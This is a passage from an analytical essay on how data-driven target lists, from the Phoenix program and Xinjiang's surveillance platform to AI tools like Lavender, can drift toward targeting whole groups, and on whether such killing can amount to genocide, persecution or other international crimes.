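The Phoenix program in South Vietnam is closer to modern targeting because it was aimed at an armed movement rather than an ethnic group. The CIA helped set it up in 1967, and South Vietnamese police and paramilitary units carried out most of it. Its targets were the organizers, tax collectors, recruiters and couriers who ran the communist movement in the villages, whom American officials called the Viet Cong infrastructure. Many of them did not fight, and under the tests Heller applied to signature strikes, recruiting or raising money would not have made them lawful targets.

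District offices collected reports from informers, prisoners and captured documents, and kept files listing suspects' names and supposed positions. American advisers helped turn these files into a computerized database. Officials set quotas for how many people each area should "neutralize," which meant killing them, capturing them or persuading them to defect.

It was easier to check whether an officer had met a quota than whether a dead villager had really collected taxes for the Viet Cong. Officers short of their quota had a reason to arrest people on weak evidence, or to report people killed in ordinary fighting as members of the infrastructure. Informers could also use the program to settle private quarrels.

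Official figures for 1968 to 1972 count 81,740 people neutralized, including 26,369 killed. They attribute only about 13 percent of the deaths, or some 3,400, to Phoenix forces. The rest occurred in conventional military operations. Probably only a minority of the people the program counted as killed, therefore, were targets chosen from the computerized list. In many cases, officials may have assigned the dead a position in the infrastructure only after they were killed, as when Israeli troops in Gaza reported dead civilians as terrorists.

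These totals don't show how much the database mattered. To find out, researchers would have to compare listed suspects with unlisted people from the same villages, using evidence from outside the program, such as the communists' own records, to check how many in each group had belonged to the movement. If listed people were much more likely both to have been members and to have been killed or captured, the list helped the program find its targets. If they were more likely to have been killed or captured but no more likely to have been members, the list only directed violence at people informers had named.

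### Xinjiang and Myanmar

The closest modern equivalents are documented as tools for detention and arrest, not for strikes. The best known is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, a region of western China with about 12 million Uyghurs, most of them Muslims. It combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phone searches and home visits. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), a study of the police app connected to it, found that the system flagged lawful behavior such as using unusually large amounts of electricity, avoiding the front door or seldom talking to neighbors.

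According to a leaked police bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, almost two thirds, to "education and training," the official name for the internment camps, and detained another 706 as criminal suspects. Nearly everyone in much of southern Xinjiang is Uyghur, so the system could fill camps with Uyghurs without giving anyone a higher score for being Uyghur. It also treated some ordinary religious activity as suspicious, which made religion a more direct proxy for ethnicity.

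The platform clearly affected who was detained and probably made mass detention faster, but it is less likely to have caused the campaign. Police in other Chinese provinces also combine personal data in large systems, but have not put a comparable share of the population in camps. In Xinjiang the government had decided on mass internment, and some local officials told journalists that they had quotas to fill. Officials could also find people through village cadres who visited families at home. A firmer estimate of the platform's effect would require comparing how many people were detained, and why, in similar counties that began using it at different times.

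Less is known about Myanmar, where the army seized power in 2021. The military government's Person Scrutinization and Monitoring System checks identity documents and records of travelers and hotel guests against lists of wanted people. Rights groups and Burmese media have linked it to arrests of government opponents and men avoiding conscription. It mainly recognizes people already on a list, whereas the Xinjiang platform also identifies new suspects. The army regularly bombs villages, but no public evidence connects these air strikes to the system.

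Myanmar is also strong evidence that a persecuting army may not need such a system. In 2017, before the coup, soldiers drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh by killing people and burning villages. The Rohingya lived largely in separate villages or neighborhoods, so the soldiers could target them by location.

### Features that recur

The five cases have some features in common, though no case clearly has all of them.

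| Case | Group field or proxy | Quota | Ways off the list | Earlier purpose of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Jewish grandparents | Deportation targets | Mostly temporary exemptions | Municipal administration, for the general register |
| Rwanda | Ethnicity | None known for killings | Local officials' rulings, false papers | Administration, school and job quotas |
| Phoenix | Suspected political role | Yes | Defection, which still counted toward the quota | Mostly collected for security purposes |
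| Xinjiang | Religious practice, place, contacts | Reported in some areas | No known independent appeal | Partly utilities, phones and travel |
| Myanmar | None known; matches wanted people | None known | No known independent appeal | Partly identity, travel and hotel records |

A field recording group membership makes it easier to find members of a group, but Phoenix shows that a list can expand without such a field if officials need more names. Like a lower cut-off, a quota can add people without new evidence. A quota may be worse, because officials who remove an innocent person must find someone else, which gives them a reason to leave mistakes uncorrected.

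Exemption from a list can also give people a false sense of safety. In November 1942 about 40,000 Jews in the Netherlands had exemptions from deportation. The Germans started withdrawing the exemptions for war workers that month, and by April 1943 they had revoked half of those issued through the Jewish Council. Some historians think the exemptions kept people from going into hiding while there was still time, although Croes doubts that this had much effect outside Amsterdam.

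In Rwanda, a Tutsi named Jovithe Ryaka lost his identity card before the genocide. A friend in the local government office issued him a new one that said he was Hutu, telling him it would be useful someday. The mayor noticed, fined the friend and issued Ryaka a card that said Tutsi, according to Ryaka's testimony at a trial that Piton attended.

The reuse of data is especially hard to prevent because people often cannot avoid handing it over. During the genocide, Rwandan officials asked clergy and others sheltering displaced people for detailed information about those they sheltered, generally saying they needed it to provide enough food. The officials also learned from it how many Tutsi were still alive and where they were staying. Human Rights Watch found that attacks often followed soon after officials collected the information.

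## When violence against suspected fighters becomes violence against a group

An army that profiles fighters usually starts with a narrower aim than the organizers of the Holocaust and the Rwandan genocide, who set out to attack a people. Research on civil wars is therefore a better guide to how its violence might spread to a whole community. Political scientists disagree about why armies in these wars kill so many civilians. Some think armies often can't tell who the enemy is, while others think they attack civilians because those civilians support the enemy. Better targeting software should save lives if the cause is ignorance, but if the aim is to punish or remove the enemy's supporters, the same software could help an army find them.

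### Killing for lack of information

The best-known theory based on ignorance comes from the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas. He calls violence selective when an armed force attacks people for what they have done, and indiscriminate when it attacks them for their ethnicity, religion or location. Kalyvas (2012) calls the second kind "collective profiling" in *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*. He argues that indiscriminate violence usually backfires, because villagers who may be attacked whether or not they help the rebels have a reason to seek the rebels' protection, if the rebels can offer it.

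Armies use indiscriminate violence anyway because it takes far fewer resources than finding the right people, according to Kalyvas's 2004 article *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*. He expects most armies to switch to selective violence eventually.

In this theory, how much a force learns from civilians depends on how firmly it controls the area. Civilians know who is helping the enemy, but they won't inform if the enemy can come back and kill them for it. Selective violence should therefore be most common where a force has most of the control but not all of it, because people there dare to inform and there are still enemy collaborators to report. Where a force has little control, it is more likely to bomb or shell.

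Kalyvas first tested these predictions on the Greek Civil War. He and Matthew Kocher then used the Hamlet Evaluation System, the U.S. military's record of who controlled each hamlet in South Vietnam. As predicted, the Vietcong killed selectively far more often in hamlets they mostly controlled than in hamlets they fully controlled, contested hamlets, or hamlets the government held. American and South Vietnamese forces bombed and shelled most heavily where the Vietcong had total control.

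The Hamlet Evaluation System was also an early case of a computer score influencing where bombs fell. The computer rated each hamlet's security on a continuous scale from 1 to 5, then rounded the rating to a whole number before printing it. Planners considered hamlet security, among other factors, when allocating air strikes, and aircraft bombed hamlets just below a rounding threshold significantly more often than similar hamlets just above it. Each score applied to everyone in the hamlet, whether they were farmers or fighters. Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, tracked control of individual hamlets over time and found that bombing shifted control toward the Vietcong.

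Some of the cases that the theory fails to explain are more relevant to profiling than the ones it explains. In the West Bank and Gaza, Ravi Bhavnani and colleagues found that Israel was more likely to use selective violence in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled. They attributed this to the huge difference in power between the two sides, which let Israel get information without controlling the territory. In one Colombian city, paramilitaries also killed selectively in neighborhoods that rebels mostly controlled, because they relied more on rebel defectors than on civilian informers. Phone surveillance goes further, because it can collect information about people who never agreed to inform, in places no soldier can safely enter.

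Indiscriminate violence doesn't always backfire. In *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves*, Downes gives the example of the Boer War of 1899–1902, in which the British defeated a guerrilla army after burning farms and putting civilians in camps, where tens of thousands died. A commander who expects such methods to work has less reason to care whether a target list is accurate.

### Killing the enemy's supporters

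Benjamin Valentino argues that governments often kill civilians on purpose because guerrillas depend on them for food, shelter and information. Guerrillas can hide, but Valentino writes in *Final Solutions* that their civilian support network is "virtually defenseless and impossible to conceal" (quoted in Political Violence at Glance, *Political Violence Thought of the Week*, 2012). Mao compared guerrillas to fish swimming in the sea of the people, and Valentino describes the strategy of killing civilians as draining the sea.

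Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay (2004), in *Draining the Sea*, tested the argument on 147 wars between 1945 and 2000. They defined mass killing as at least 50,000 intentional civilian deaths within five years. Mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars. Among guerrilla wars, it was much more likely when the guerrillas had strong, active support from the local population or posed a major military threat to the government.

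The direction of cause and effect is less certain. Kalyvas (2004), in *The Urban Bias in Research on Civil Wars*, points out that villagers may join or support guerrillas because the army has already killed their relatives. Popular support may also depend on who controls the territory, so its link to mass killing could be spurious. Kalyvas adds that most accounts of these wars come from people in cities. Valentino, for example, treats Guatemala's rebels as strong and popular, but research in the villages suggested otherwise. A more recent article, *Civilized Barbarism*, criticizes the statistical study for combining colonial, civil and interstate wars, even though armies may have different reasons for attacking civilians in each.

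These objections weaken the claim that popular support causes mass killing. They are less of a problem for the finding that guerrilla wars are unusually dangerous for civilians. That finding matters most for profiling, because an army fighting uniformed soldiers has little need to infer from phone records who is a fighter.

### Attacking one group and sparing others

Collective targeting partly fits both categories, because the attacker chooses one group and spares others but makes no distinction among the people inside it. Cederman, Schubiger and colleagues (2020) call such violence "group-selective," a term from the political scientist Scott Straus. The group need not be ethnic. Brandsch (2020) applies the term to attacks on villages, tribes and families in Turkey, Chechnya and Algeria.

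Kalyvas gives an example of the reasoning behind it. An American lieutenant in Vietnam loaded two dozen peasants onto a truck for interrogation and told a reporter that they must be Vietcong sympathizers. Otherwise, he asked, "Why don't they live in the city?"

A lack of information can lead to collective targeting. Oxford Research Group's *Targeting Civilians in Civil Conflicts* describes research on African wars from 1989 to 2009 that found that ethnic background can serve as a cue for whom to attack. But in Colombia, collective targeting began when armed groups got more information. The FARC, a guerrilla army, founded the Unión Patriótica, a political party that ran in local elections. Paramilitaries could see from the results where the party's supporters lived. According to a summary by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, the political scientist Abbey Steele found that collective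 targeting and the expulsion of whole communities became a feature of the war only after those elections.

The votes showed which communities supported the party, but not which residents did. Such information makes it easier for an army to attack neighborhoods that vote for the enemy, whereas knowing who planted a bomb allows it to target the person responsible.

People can remain under suspicion after they flee. Steele (2018), in *IDP resettlement and Collective Targeting during civil wars*, argues that armed groups single out displaced people because of where they came from and when they left, assuming they collaborated with the losing side. A phone's location history contains both the place and the date of departure.

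Straus distinguishes group-selective violence from group-destructive violence, which is meant to destroy the group, and treats genocide as the latter. Leaders turn to genocide when they come to see a group as a permanent danger they can neither win over nor contain. In *Making and Unmaking Nations* (2015), Straus compares Rwanda and Sudan with Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal, which also had armed rebellions but no genocide. He argues that much of the difference lay in the stories leaders told about whom the country belonged to. Where a founding leader had described the nation as a home for many peoples, it was harder to present one of them as the enemy. Restraints such as an economy that depended on peace, or an army too weak for a long campaign of killing, also helped prevent genocide.

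On this account, collective targeting can stop well short of genocide. Paramilitaries who want a neighborhood may lose interest in its residents after driving them out.

### Why a profile is hard to classify

These theories predict different effects of profiling. If Kalyvas is right that armies kill indiscriminately because selective violence takes too many resources, software that produces names with little effort should make them more selective. If Valentino is right, a government that wants to destroy the guerrillas' base of support could use the same software to identify their supporters. Steele's work suggests that the outcome depends on whether the data records what individuals did or which communities they belong to.

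A profile can seem to pick out suspected fighters when it actually picks out members of a group. In the invented case of Christo, the army's file on him describes his own calls, friends and movements, but many people in his town would have similar files.

This differs from an ordinary mistake in selective violence. If an informer lies and says that Christo planted a bomb, killing him is an error, but the army acted on a claim about something he did. A high score may not be based on any such claim. An army that killed people because of such scores would record each strike as an attack on a specific suspect, but much of the violence would be indiscriminate by Kalyvas's definition.

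The difference also has military consequences. Selective violence deters people because they can avoid it by not helping the enemy, but they can't control whether their cousins join an armed group. If Kalyvas's theory holds, killing people for their contacts should drive their relatives toward the enemy much as shelling does. The army might not understand why, because it would have recorded the campaign as precise.

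Using a global dataset on the ethnicity of civilian victims, Cederman and colleagues found that when a state attacks civilians from an ethnic group, that group becomes more likely to be involved in an ethnic civil war. Their evidence that such attacks escalate wars already under way is more tentative. If a profile wrongly treats a community as hostile, the resulting strikes could therefore turn some of its members into fighters and make the profile more accurate over time.

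Researchers could test this by comparing strikes based on evidence of a hostile act with strikes based only on a score, and checking where recruitment rose afterward. They would need the army's target files, which no army has released for this purpose.

### Internet access and killings in Syria

The Syrian civil war provides the closest quantitative test of whether surveillance makes a state's violence more selective. The government could restrict internet access by region. Cutting it off made it harder for opponents to organize but also deprived the government of messages that could identify them. Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, expected killing to be more targeted where the internet stayed on, especially in areas the government did not fully control.

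Anita Gohdes sorted reports of killings in Syria into targeted and untargeted ones using supervised text classification, in which software learns from examples that people have labeled. Killings were more likely to be targeted in areas with more internet access. In preliminary results, Gohdes (2014) found that about one in four killings were targeted in governorates (provinces) with full internet access, compared with less than one in ten in those with none.

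This supports Kalyvas on the value of information, but three out of four killings were still untargeted with full access. The shares alone don't show whether surveillance saved anyone. In a governorate with 900 untargeted killings and 100 targeted ones, the targeted share would rise from 10 to 25 percent if untargeted killings fell to 300, but also if they stayed at 900 and targeted killings tripled to 300.

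Another explanation is that the government cut the internet where it was about to launch an offensive, in which case the offensive would account for both the blackout and the shelling. This fits Gohdes's argument that the government coordinated the two as part of a larger campaign of repression, but it makes the effect of information harder to isolate. Outages caused by technical faults would provide a cleaner comparison, if there were enough of them.

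For profiling, the study's most important limitation is that "targeted" killings may include people who had not done what the killers suspected. Reports of a death can show that the killers singled someone out, but often don't show whether their suspicion was correct. If Syrian intelligence had chosen people by their home villages and contacts, and agents had then arrested and killed them one by one, the killings could still look targeted. The study therefore shows that access to digital information can change how a state kills, but not whether it makes the state better at distinguishing its opponents from their neighbors.

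### The UN Framework

The United Nations published its Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes in 2014 to help officials assess the risk of genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. It lists 14 risk factors, each with more specific indicators. Eight factors apply to all three crimes, and each of the other six applies to only one.

The Framework says little about technology. Stimson Center's *Technological Change and the UN Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes* (2022) examined six of the risk factors and recommended revising all of them:

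| Risk factor | What new technology could change |
|---|---|
| 4. Motives and incentives | Core motives probably stay the same, but unequal access to technology may create new grievances |
| 5. Capacity to commit atrocity crimes | Surveillance helps perpetrators track and target victims, and communications technology helps them recruit |
| 7. Enabling circumstances or preparatory action | AI surveillance may spread without safeguards, and fake videos can incite violence |
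| 10. Signs of intent to destroy a protected group | Leaders may reveal intent through unofficial online accounts as well as official documents |
| 12. Signs of a plan to attack civilians | Software may discriminate without anyone intending it, including in health care and housing |
| 13. Serious threats to people protected by the law of war | Autonomous weapons make it less clear who is responsible for an attack |

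The most useful point for target selection is that the Framework's fifth risk factor, on capacity, considers weapons, money, personnel and training but does not mention the ability to track and target victims. The Stimson Center gives China's surveillance of Uyghurs and Myanmar's use of surveillance technology as examples of what the factor omits. The Center's assessment of weapons concentrates on systems that select and attack targets without human input, so it is less useful for decision-support systems like Lavender.

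The Stimson Center also suggests monitoring how much governments invest in surveillance. That alone would be a poor warning sign, because many governments buy surveillance technology and few commit mass atrocities. Most of the warnings would be false alarms, as most of the phones on the NSA's courier list probably were. The Center acknowledges that lawful use of AI surveillance should not be equated with a threat of atrocity, and recommends looking at whether a government has safeguards in place. That is a better indicator, but it is still only indirectly related to how a government chooses whom to kill.

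### Signs that a target list is drifting toward a group

Signs tied to the target list should be more informative. The UN Framework and research on civil wars suggest several, although nobody has tested them as predictors. Each could also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What to compare over time | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of a member widens to include police, clerks or relatives | Written definitions and the labels in training data | The armed group has begun using these people in combat |
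| New names have only group traits in common | The share of new files that contain evidence of a hostile act | Fighters have become better at hiding what they do |
| The list grows without new intelligence | Changes to cut-offs and quotas, and the dates of new evidence | The earlier cut-off missed too many fighters |
| One community's share of the list grows faster than its share of confirmed fighters | Home districts of listed people and of captured fighters | The army has captured fighters mainly in other places |
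| Attacks follow people who have fled the fighting | Where displaced victims came from and where they died | Fighters fled with them |
| Leaders describe the community itself as the enemy | Speeches, orders and online posts | The rhetoric is for voters and does not affect orders |

A community's share of the list means little unless it is compared with the community's share of captured fighters, because fighters may really come mostly from one place. Suppose 60 percent of captured fighters come from an eastern district, as do 600 of the first 1,000 people on the list. The army then expands the list to 10,000 people, 9,000 of them from the east, so easterners make up 8,400 of the 9,000 people added, or 93 percent. If the east still accounts for only 60 percent of captured fighters, people are probably now being added for belonging to the community rather than to the armed group.

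Journalists and monitoring groups can follow speeches, the locations of strikes and the origins of the dead, but only the army has the definitions, cut-offs and files. In Gaza, the public learned that the definition of an operative had widened to include civil defense workers only because intelligence officers talked to a reporter.

The signs also point to different dangers. The first four could appear in a target list because commanders are careless or short of targets, with no wish to harm the community as such. In Straus's terms, that would be group-selective violence at most. Leaders who call a whole people a permanent threat are a stronger sign of genocide, even if their target lists are short. If such leaders also have a list that shows the first four signs, it gives them a way to act on what they say, although a court would need more evidence to establish intent.

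### The objection that intent matters more than software

Many scholars would say that this gives software too much importance. Genocide happens because leaders decide to destroy a group, and they have done it with paper registers, roadblocks and neighbors' knowledge. Straus's comparison supports this view because it attributes the differences between countries mainly to what their leaders believed and what restrained them. The Stimson Center thinks technology has probably left the core motives for atrocities unchanged. The Lemkin Institute's *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, War, and the New Dystopia* (2026) makes a similar point about the motives for war, but the institute, which campaigns against genocide, also warns that AI has drastically sped up the killing of civilians.

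The objection convincingly explains why genocides begin. The usual reply is that capacity still affects how many people die and how quickly. The UN Framework treats atrocities as hard to commit because they take people and resources, and Straus lists a lack of capacity among the restraints. Software that finds victims faster would weaken that restraint and leave less time for outside governments to react or for people within the state to object.

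How much replacing staff with software would weaken the restraint depends partly on how many people mass killing requires. Valentino argues that a small group can carry it out while most of the population stays passive. If so, replacing some of the staff would make little difference. Kalyvas replies that this overlooks people who denounce others, an indirect form of participation that historians seldom notice. In the occupied Netherlands, the police relied on informers to find Jews who had left their registered addresses. A modern government might be able to use people's phones and contacts to find them in hiding, even if no neighbor informed on them.

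The objection also applies only to genocide. Collective targeting doesn't require a decision to destroy a group, so a commander who wants only to defeat an armed group can still end up killing people largely because of where they live and who their relatives are.

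## Whether profile-based killing can amount to genocide or another international crime

On November 19, 2026, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between states, ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. It was the court's first finding that a state was responsible for committing genocide, and only the fourth time since the Holocaust that an international court had ruled that genocide took place (van den Berg and Deutsch, *World court finds Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya population*, 2026). Myanmar had argued that it was fighting an armed group. An army that killed people from a list of suspected fighters would probably make the same argument, so the ruling helps show how judges might test it.

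### The protected group

People whom a model scores above a cut-off form a statistical group, but the Genocide Convention does not protect people for having similar call patterns. Profile-based killing can be genocide only if the victims also belong to a group that the Convention covers and the perpetrators attack them for that reason.

Judges don't need a scientific test of who belongs to a protected group. Hutu and Tutsi shared a language and religion. The Rwanda tribunal's first genocide judgment, in the Akayesu case of 1998, relied partly on the fact that the state had classified people on their identity cards. Later judgments also considered how the perpetrators saw their victims. If killers treat a man as a member of a minority, being wrong about his ancestry does not necessarily help their defense.

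An attacker's perception cannot turn any set of people into a protected group, however. In the Stakić case, prosecutors at the Yugoslavia tribunal wanted to treat all the "non-Serbs" in a Bosnian district as one group. The appeals judges refused in 2006, holding that a protected group must be defined by an identity its members share, not by one they lack. An army that classed everybody outside its own community as hostile might therefore be attacking several protected groups, and prosecutors would have to prove genocide separately for each.

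If commanders intend to destroy a minority, identifying its members by proxies such as dialect, district and family name is no defense, because the victims still belong to the minority. If a model selects mostly members of a minority without anyone intending it, the victims also belong to a protected group, but the intent required for genocide is missing. Intent is usually the harder element to prove. In the International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the judges devoted three paragraphs to whether the Rohingya were a protected group and 96 to intent.

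### Why known error is not intent to destroy

Genocide requires intent to destroy a group physically or biologically, not just to defeat it, scatter it or drive it out. Both sides in the Myanmar case accepted this reading, according to Deen-Racsmány's *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal “Intent to Destroy”* (2026).

An army does not have genocidal intent just because it mistakes farmers for fighters or knows how often it does so. The Israeli officers who described Lavender said the army knowingly accepted such errors. That shows serious disregard for the lives of people wrongly listed. But a commander could accept their deaths and still prefer a list with no mistakes, whereas someone trying to destroy a people would have no reason to regret the errors.

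Some scholars would lower this bar. In *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, Martin (2026) describes a debate over whether intent means purpose or knowledge. Courts have generally followed the purpose reading, which requires that the perpetrator aim to destroy the group. Under the knowledge reading, taking part in a campaign while knowing that it will destroy the group could be enough. Even then, knowing a target list's error rate would not by itself establish genocide, because a commander can know that the list contains thousands of mistakes without believing that the strikes will destroy a substantial part of a protected group.

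Refusing to correct errors is stronger evidence of intent. Suppose auditors tell a commander that nearly everyone recently added to a target list comes from one minority and that few of them are fighters, and the commander keeps attacking them. The commander may want to destroy the minority, but may instead be under pressure to carry out more strikes or be indifferent to who dies. To find genocidal intent, judges would need evidence that ruled out these less serious explanations.

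Perpetrators rarely write down a plan to commit genocide, so courts usually infer intent from conduct. The ICJ's test, developed in cases that Bosnia and Croatia brought against Serbia, requires "fully conclusive" evidence. Where there is no proven plan, genocidal intent must be the only inference that judges could reasonably draw from the pattern of conduct. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) describes these rules as designed to make findings of genocide rare. Only the killings at Srebrenica met the standard in the Bosnian case, decided in 2007, and nothing did in the Croatian case. The court held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent and punish the genocide at Srebrenica, but not for committing it.

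### Srebrenica and men of military age

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia that the UN had declared a safe area. They sent about 25,000 women, children and elderly people away on buses and killed 7,000 to 8,000 men and boys. In 2001 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted General Radislav Krstić, who commanded the army corps in the area, of genocide. In 2004 its appeals judges upheld the finding that genocide had occurred but reduced Krstić's conviction to aiding and abetting it.

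Krstić's lawyers argued that the killers had chosen men of military age because they were potential soldiers, and that an army that intended to destroy the Muslims of Srebrenica would not have let the women and children go. An army that profiled fighters by age and sex could make a similar argument.

The judges rejected it partly because the killers had made no real attempt to find out who was a fighter. Soldiers said they would screen the men for war criminals, but they took and later burned the men's identity papers. They killed boys, elderly men and some men with severe disabilities. Most of the victims were prisoners when they died, so killing them was unlawful even if they had fought.

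The judges also considered how the killings would affect the community. Srebrenica's roughly 40,000 Muslims made up under 3 percent of the Muslims in Bosnia, but the appeals judges considered them a substantial part of that group because of the town's strategic location and prominence as a safe area. In a patriarchal community, losing nearly all the men would make it very hard for the survivors to rebuild, and many widows could not remarry while their husbands were officially missing. The judges found that the Bosnian Serb command must have known this. Expelling the women and children, which the defense had presented as mercy, removed any remaining chance of the community recovering. The trial judges also pointed to the killers' attempt to hide the bodies by digging up mass graves and reburying the remains elsewhere.

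In Krstić, the appeals judges defined the targeted part of the group as the Muslims of Srebrenica, including women and children, and treated the killing of the men as a way of destroying that community. The judgment therefore does not establish that killing military-age men is genocide whenever they come from one ethnic group. Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, killed the men they took prisoner and expelled everyone else, which the United States did not do in Pakistan.

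A case from Darfur, in western Sudan, shows how killing selectively can count against a finding of genocide. In January 2004 government and militia forces rounded up people from several villages of the Fur, an ethnic group. They executed people named on a written list, then killed 205 young men whom they accused of being rebels, and spared about 800 others. The UN commission of inquiry on Darfur concluded in 2005 that the attackers intended to kill suspected rebels and empty the villages, not to destroy the Fur.

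The commission's reasoning is open to question, since killing young men and expelling everyone else resembles what happened at Srebrenica. The International Criminal Court later issued an arrest warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, that included genocide. But the commission's conclusion shows that a target list can help the defense. If an army can prove that it used a list to tell suspected fighters from their neighbors, and let the neighbors live, judges have an explanation for the killing other than intent to destroy the group.

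### The Myanmar ruling

Myanmar offered such an explanation for its "clearance operations" of 2017, saying it was fighting the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, which had attacked police and army posts. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unofficial guide to the judgment, the judges accepted that the attacks had happened but found many features of the operations "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations." Myanmar's forces had killed at least 10,000 people and destroyed all or part of about 392 villages.

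The court inferred intent from four groups of facts (deHahn, 2026, *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people*). Myanmar had discriminated against the Rohingya and spread hate speech about them. Its forces burned Rohingya villages while non-Rohingya areas in the same places "remained untouched." They targeted children and committed sexual violence that degraded whole communities. The attacks were also large and systematic. Myanmar's forces killed about 1.2 percent of the Rohingya in the country, so a finding of genocide does not depend on killing a large share of the group.

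The comparison between neighboring villages would be the easiest part of the reasoning to apply to profiling. Suppose rebels operate equally in minority and majority villages, but the army adds minority residents to its target list on much weaker evidence. Ethnicity would then explain the choice of targets better than rebel activity does. This would be good evidence of discrimination, but judges would still need further evidence, such as the killing of children at close range in Myanmar, to infer an intent to destroy.

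Nine judges found that Myanmar had committed genocide and six disagreed. The dissenters did not doubt that its forces had committed serious abuses, but they considered forced displacement and collective punishment reasonable alternative explanations. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, points out that both sides accepted that an army can have several aims at once, so wanting to expel people does not rule out also wanting to destroy the group. By the same reasoning, proving that an army genuinely wanted to kill fighters would not automatically defeat a charge of genocide.

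Whether the court lowered the standard for finding genocidal intent is disputed. Cohen and Shany, in *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), argue that its approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Marko Milanovic, in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), thinks the court kept its strict test but assessed the evidence much more flexibly. His description seems more accurate, since the majority applied the same formula as in the Bosnian and Croatian cases, but the practical effect for future defendants may be similar either way.

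### Crimes that do not require intent to destroy a group

Three other crimes could cover profile-based killing without proof of an intent to destroy anyone's group.

| Crime | Whom the perpetrator must attack | What the perpetrator must intend | Main difficulty in a profiling case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide | Members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group | To destroy at least a substantial part of the group | The army may only have wanted to kill fighters |
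| Persecution | People singled out for a group identity, including political identity or gender | To discriminate | A model can have unequal effects that nobody intended |
| Extermination | Civilians, as part of a mass killing | To kill on a large scale | The army may have believed most victims were fighters |
| Attacking civilians | Civilians, even in a single attack | To attack them; courts disagree on whether recklessness is enough | The attacker may have believed the victim was a fighter |

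Persecution and extermination are crimes against humanity, so they must be part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population. That population can include some fighters, but civilians must be the main object of the attack. An army with an accurate target list could argue strongly that civilians were not its main target, but that argument would be much weaker if the army had lowered the cut-off for inclusion until most people on the list were civilians, and knew it.

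Persecution is the crime that best fits a profile that uses proxies for group identity. Prosecutors must prove that people were targeted for their identity, but not that anyone intended to destroy the group. Persecution also covers more kinds of groups than genocide does. For example, a rule that treated every man in a district as a fighter could be persecution on grounds of gender, although the Genocide Convention does not protect men as a group.

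The war crime of attacking civilians does not require discrimination or a large-scale attack. The main dispute is whether recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is enough. In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal held that it was when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops had sniped at and shelled civilians in Sarajevo. The International Criminal Court's stricter statute normally requires a person to intend a result or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events, and the court's judges have interpreted such knowledge as near certainty.

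The difference matters for scored lists. Suppose 90 percent of the people on a list are fighters, and the army attacks everyone on it one at a time. In each strike, the commander believes that the target is probably a fighter. But if the errors are independent, there is a more than 99 percent chance that at least one of 50 strikes targets a civilian. Under the Galić standard, prosecutors could argue that the commander took an unjustified risk each time, especially if a few more minutes of checking would have reduced it. Under the stricter standard, the outcome may depend on whether judges look at each strike or at the whole campaign. International courts have not settled this question for statistical targeting.

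The argument is simpler when the list is much less accurate. A commander who knows that only 5 percent of the people on a list are fighters also knows that each of them is very probably a civilian, so it would be hard to maintain that the attacks were aimed at fighters.

None of these calculations includes people who die because they are at home with a target. If the target really is a fighter, the question is whether the expected civilian deaths were excessive. The International Criminal Court's statute makes clearly excessive attacks a war crime in conflicts between states but does not list them as a war crime in wars against armed groups.

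### Commanders, analysts, designers and suppliers

Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, warns that AI targeting divides responsibility for killing among software designers, data engineers, military controllers and political leaders until no one bears it fully. Governments can then blame deaths on a faulty algorithm. This is a real danger, but courts have long tried crimes that many people carried out together, and they judge each person by what that person did and knew.

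Commanders are the most exposed to prosecution because they make the final decision to attack. Andersin wants them to know more about the technology and to take enough time to verify its proposals. The International Criminal Court can convict military commanders who did not know that their troops were committing crimes, if they should have known and failed to act. A commander who set a cut-off without asking how many civilians it would add to the target list could fall under this rule, but only if a subordinate had committed a crime.

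An analyst who approves a name in 20 seconds, honestly believing the list is reliable, may be negligent for not checking, but negligence is not enough for any of these crimes. An analyst who knows that a man is a civilian and approves him as a target anyway could be guilty of a war crime, even when following orders, if the order was obviously unlawful.

Designers and suppliers would usually be charged with aiding the crime. In Krstić's case, the appeals judges found that he knew some senior officers intended genocide and let them use his corps' troops and resources, but that he did not share their intent. Under that reasoning, an engineer who kept a targeting system running after learning that commanders were using it to destroy a people could be guilty of aiding genocide without wanting it. The International Criminal Court's statute may require more, because it says helpers must act "for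 the purpose of facilitating" the crime.

Suppliers of other tools have faced such charges. In 1946 a British military court convicted the owner of a German firm and his deputy for supplying poison gas to Auschwitz, and acquitted a technician who had no influence over the sales. Dutch courts convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq chemicals used to make mustard gas. They acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of an intent to destroy the Kurds.

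In *Artificial Genocidal Intelligence*, the digital rights group Access Now argues that Google, Amazon and Meta risk complicity in atrocities in Gaza. Google and Amazon supply Israel's government with cloud computing and machine learning under a contract called Project Nimbus. The allegation against Meta is weaker and rests on a suggestion that WhatsApp data fed into Lavender. The International Criminal Court can try the companies' managers but not the companies themselves. General cloud services are less directly connected to a killing than poison gas or a purpose-built scoring model, so a prosecutor would have to show what the services did for targeting and what the managers knew.

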